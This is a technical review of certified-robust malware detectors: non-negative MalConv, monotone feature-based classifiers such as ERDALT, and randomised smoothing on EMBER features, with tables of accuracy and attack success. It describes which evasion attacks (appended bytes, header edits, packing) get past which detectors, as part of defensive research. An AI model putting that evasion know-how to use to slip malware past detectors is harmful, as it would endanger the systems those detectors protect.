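A guarantee against unlimited added content requires a monotone detector, one whose malware score never falls when an attacker adds content. If it flags a program, it also flags every larger file that contains that program intact. A traditional signature that looks for a byte sequence anywhere in the file is monotone, because appended bytes can't remove a match. A detector that calls every file malware is also monotone, so the difficulty is in making a monotone detector accurate.

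Suppose a window detector called a file malicious as soon as 10 windows voted malicious, regardless of the benign votes. Appending whole windows could then never help an attacker. But if the base classifier mislabels 5% of benign windows, a legitimate program with 1,954 windows gets about 98 malicious votes, while malware with 20 windows can't get more than 20. A majority vote corrects for file length, but an attacker can exploit that correction by padding the file.

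### Non-negative weights

Íncer Romeo and colleagues proposed monotone classifiers for malware detection in 2018. The same year, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues built a monotone version of MalConv by forbidding negative weights (*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*).

Appended bytes leave the old filter responses in place, so each of MalConv's pooled maxima $m_c$ either rises or stays the same. If a single output layer follows, the score is

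$$s=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_c w_c\,m_c\Big),\qquad w_c\ge 0,$$

and it can't fall when the maxima rise. In ordinary MalConv, filters that respond to benign patterns can have negative weights, which appending attacks exploit. Training with the constraint pushes those weights towards zero. Benign features then help only to set $b$, which determines how much evidence of malice the detector demands.

The guarantee depends on several conditions. If there are more layers after the pooling step, all of them need non-negative weights, because one unconstrained layer can turn a higher maximum into a lower score. The network must also have a single output for malice. A softmax output layer instead computes one score for malware and one for benign software and compares them. With non-negative weights $u_c$ for malware and $v_c$ for benign, the verdict depends on

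$$\sum_c (u_c-v_c)\,m_c,$$

where the differences can be negative. If a filter has weights of 1 and 3, raising its maximum by 2 adds 2 to the malware score and 6 to the benign score. Fleshman and colleagues cite a proof that a non-negative network with softmax is equivalent to some unconstrained network.

The original stretches must also stay intact, which rules out insertions that shift later bytes or push them past the 2 MB limit. Even appended bytes may change the last stretch, because the program often fills only part of it.

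### The first tests

Fleshman and colleagues trained on 2 million files and attacked 1,000 malicious ones by appending an unused section and optimising its bytes with gradients. The attack evaded MalConv on 95.4% of files and the non-negative version on 0.6%. Without an attack, the non-negative version was less accurate than MalConv (89.4% compared with 94.1%), mostly because it detected less of the malware (88.8% compared with 97.2%).

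In theory, no file should have evaded the non-negative version. Fleshman and colleagues attribute the evasions to the special symbol that fills the unused part of the input. Both networks had learned to treat this symbol as weak evidence of malice, and the new section replaced some of those symbols. Random bytes in the section worked just as well, so the optimised content was not responsible.

However, max pooling makes this explanation incomplete. All stretches that contain only padding give the same response, so replacing some of them can't lower any maximum while others remain. Adding a 100,000-byte section to a program of the same length still leaves 3,800 such stretches. The cause may instead be a change to the stretch that held the program's last bytes, or to the header, because a new section needs an entry in the section table. Fleshman and colleagues suggest representing the padding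 symbol by zeros, but this would not address either change.

Their second detector comes closer to a true guarantee. It checks which of about a million common six-byte sequences occur anywhere in the file. One insertion inside the program can break at most five overlapping sequences. An attacker always evaded the ordinary version by adding 41 benign sequences, but never evaded the non-negative version. The non-negative version was less accurate, at 91.1% compared with 95.5%.

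Fleshman and colleagues also suggest using an unconstrained model by default and switching to the non-negative one when an attack seems to be under way. The guarantee would then depend on the switch, which an attacker could try to avoid triggering.

*Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) tried softer constraints to recover accuracy in networks that take yes-or-no features as input. An attacker may be able to exploit any negative weight that remains, so softer constraints don't provide the same proof.

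Non-negative weights also don't make every architecture monotone. *Mal2GCN* (Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili, 2021) applies them to a network whose input is a graph of function calls. The basic design averages results over all functions, and adding empty functions lowers the average even if every weight is positive. A monotone version would need a sum or a maximum instead.

### Do later attacks refute the idea?

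Saha and colleagues tested a non-negative MalConv alongside DRSM. The non-negative version classified 88.36% of the test files correctly, compared with 98.61% for ordinary MalConv. The table gives attack success rates on 200 malicious files per detector.

| Attack | MalConv | Non-negative MalConv | Would the guarantee apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appended bytes, white-box | 82.5% | 23.5% | yes, except in the last partial stretch |
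| Added benign sections, black-box | 24% | 45.5% | not to the header edits |
| Lengthened DOS header, white-box | 98% | 26.5% | no, it moves later bytes |
| Header fields, white-box | 26.5% | 58.5% | no |
| Header fields, black-box | 11% | 55.5% | no |
| DOS header, fully overwritten, black-box | 10% | 55.5% | no |

The header attacks are consistent with the theory, because they overwrite bytes and so can remove evidence of malice. But they show that this network was more fragile than ordinary MalConv against changes of a few dozen bytes. White-box and black-box header attacks all succeeded on 54–58.5% of files, which suggests that many files scored barely above the threshold and that almost any change to the header was enough to evade detection. This could also explain the result for added sections, which require header edits.

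The 23.5% figure for appended bytes is harder to reconcile with a monotone network. The attack added at most 10 KB and left the headers alone, so only the last partial stretch could have lost evidence. An implementation fault seems more likely. Saha and colleagues describe MalConv as ending in a softmax layer and the defence as a constraint on the last layer's weights. If their non-negative version kept the softmax, it was not guaranteed to be monotone.

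The same fault affects a public model, the non-negative MalConv that Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* gave contestants as one of three targets. Gibert and colleagues report that this model is faulty because its developers trained it with softmax. They found no public code or weights for the original non-negative MalConv and could not reproduce its results, so they left the method out of their experiments.

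These findings reveal problems with particular implementations and don't undermine the argument for a correctly built network. But almost all the evidence that such a network works well on raw bytes comes from Fleshman and colleagues, and nobody seems to have confirmed it independently.

### Features that an attacker can only increase

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, extend the idea from added bytes to any list of changes. Let $M$ be the set of transformations available to the attacker, and write $P\preceq_M P'$ if some series of them turns program $P$ into $P'$. A detector extracts features $\phi(P)$, computes a score $f(\phi(P))$ and flags the program if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. It is robust if

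$$P\preceq_M P' \;\text{ and }\; f(\phi(P))\ge\tau \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(\phi(P'))\ge\tau.$$

The definition sets no limit on the number of transformations. The paper's first result is that the detector is robust if no transformation in $M$ lowers any feature and $f$ never falls when a feature rises. The proof takes one step, since $\phi(P)\le\phi(P')$ implies $f(\phi(P))\le f(\phi(P'))$.

The second result, a converse, is that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one that works on suitably processed features. The processing can rank programs by the robust detector's own score, so the theorem proves that suitable features exist but does not help find them.

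Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features that they judged hard to reduce without the source code, including the number of sections, the number of imported functions and signs of a modified DOS stub. The certificate depends on this judgement, but packing, which compresses a program and unpacks it when it runs, can hide most of the imported functions without the source code. The proof therefore holds only if $M$ excludes packing.

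Their second detector, ERDALT, learns suitable features from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker can replace calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to CreateFileEx. One count falls by 1 and the other rises by 1, so neither is safe alone, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT's first layer learns such sums. If $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n$ are the feature changes that the attacker's steps cause, and the linear layer $L$ satisfies $L(\delta_i)\ge 0$ for each, then

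$$L(\phi(P'))-L(\phi(P))=\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\delta_i)\ge 0,$$

and a monotone network on top preserves the verdict. The proof requires a finite, known set of possible changes. In practice, ERDALT learns from 1,033 adversarial examples, and Gimenez and colleagues do not claim a certificate for it.

The tests used 55,000 malicious and 4,611 benign files, plus eight black-box attacks on 200 malicious files that each detector had caught. The table gives the ROC AUC, for which guessing scores 50%, and the share of files still detected under every attack. EMBER here means a standard set of several thousand measured features.

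| Detector | Features | ROC AUC | Withstood all attacks | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 40 chosen | 92.3% | 99.0% | no |
| Monotone boosted trees | 40 chosen | 76.2% | 100% | yes |
| Monotone network | 40 chosen | 69.0% | 100% | yes |
| Monotone boosted trees | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% | no |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% | no |

The certificate lowers the boosted trees' AUC by 16 points, while ordinary trees on the same features already withstand nearly every attack. Careful choice of features therefore provides most of the practical protection in this test. Monotone trees on EMBER features are easy to evade because adding content can lower many of those features. For example, adding other bytes reduces the share of the file made up of a given byte value.

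### What a radius in feature space covers

Giri and colleagues also work with EMBER features, but they return to a limited budget. Each of their randomised copies lacks a fifth of the feature groups, and a tenth of the remaining features carry Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. From the 50 votes, the detector computes a lower bound $\underline{p}$ on the winning share, at 99.9% confidence, and reports the radius

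$$R=0.3\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With a 50–0 vote, $R$ is just under 0.3. The distance is the square root of the summed squared changes over all 2,381 features.

This radius does not translate into a number of bytes. If a feature is a plain count, such as the number of strings, adding one string changes it by 1, more than three times the largest radius. Giri and colleagues don't describe any rescaling that would make this change smaller. But an edit that leaves all the features unchanged uses up none of the radius, however many bytes it affects.

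A more basic problem with the proof is that its formula comes from image smoothing and assumes Gaussian noise on every input value. Here, any given feature is neither removed nor given noise in 72% of the copies. Suppose a decision tree labels a file benign only when one feature lies strictly between 0.98 and 1.00, and the malicious file has a value of exactly 1.00. The tree labels almost every copy malicious, so the reported radius is close to 0.3. But lowering the feature by 0.01 makes the tree label about 72% of the copies benign, so the formula doesn't certify this detector as described.

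The experiments don't fill the gap. The smoothed classifier's clean accuracy is 99.81%, slightly above the unsmoothed classifier's 99.75%. But the engine that rewrote the malware barely affected either classifier, with detection rates of 99.86% and 99.80%, respectively. A clear difference appeared only after Giri and colleagues added noise directly to the features, and noisy features may not correspond to any working program.

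### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What may change | How much | Proof | Performance without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-Del at 99.5% | any bytes | up to 138 edits | statistical | at least 91% accuracy, Sleipnir2 |
| DRSM, 24 windows | one overwritten run | up to about 920 KB | exact | 90.24% accuracy, PACE |
| 512-byte windows | one overwritten run or payload | less than half the file overwritten, or about its length added | exact, with corrections for insertions | 96.06% accuracy, BODMAS |
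| Non-negative MalConv | appended content that leaves old stretches intact | no limit | exact | 89.4% accuracy, private data |
| Monotone trees, 40 features | anything that lowers no feature | no limit | exact | 76.2% AUC, mixed sources |
| Smoothed EMBER features | measured features | distance below 0.3 | statistical, but the formula doesn't fit the noise | 99.81% accuracy, VirusShare and other sources |

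The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the detectors, because the files come from different years and sources and one figure is an AUC. The 91% for RS-Del is certified accuracy at 128 bytes, so it is only a lower bound on clean accuracy. The 99.81% comes from a random split of one collection, so the training and test files may be closely related.

Only Saha and colleagues compared DRSM with non-negative MalConv on the same files, and every version of DRSM was more accurate. Even this comparison may not show how much accuracy a detector loses by having an unlimited guarantee. If their non-negative network did end in softmax, it could still use evidence of benign behaviour, and the ten-point loss may come from difficulties in training it. The 4.7-point drop that Fleshman and colleagues found is probably a better estimate for MalConv.
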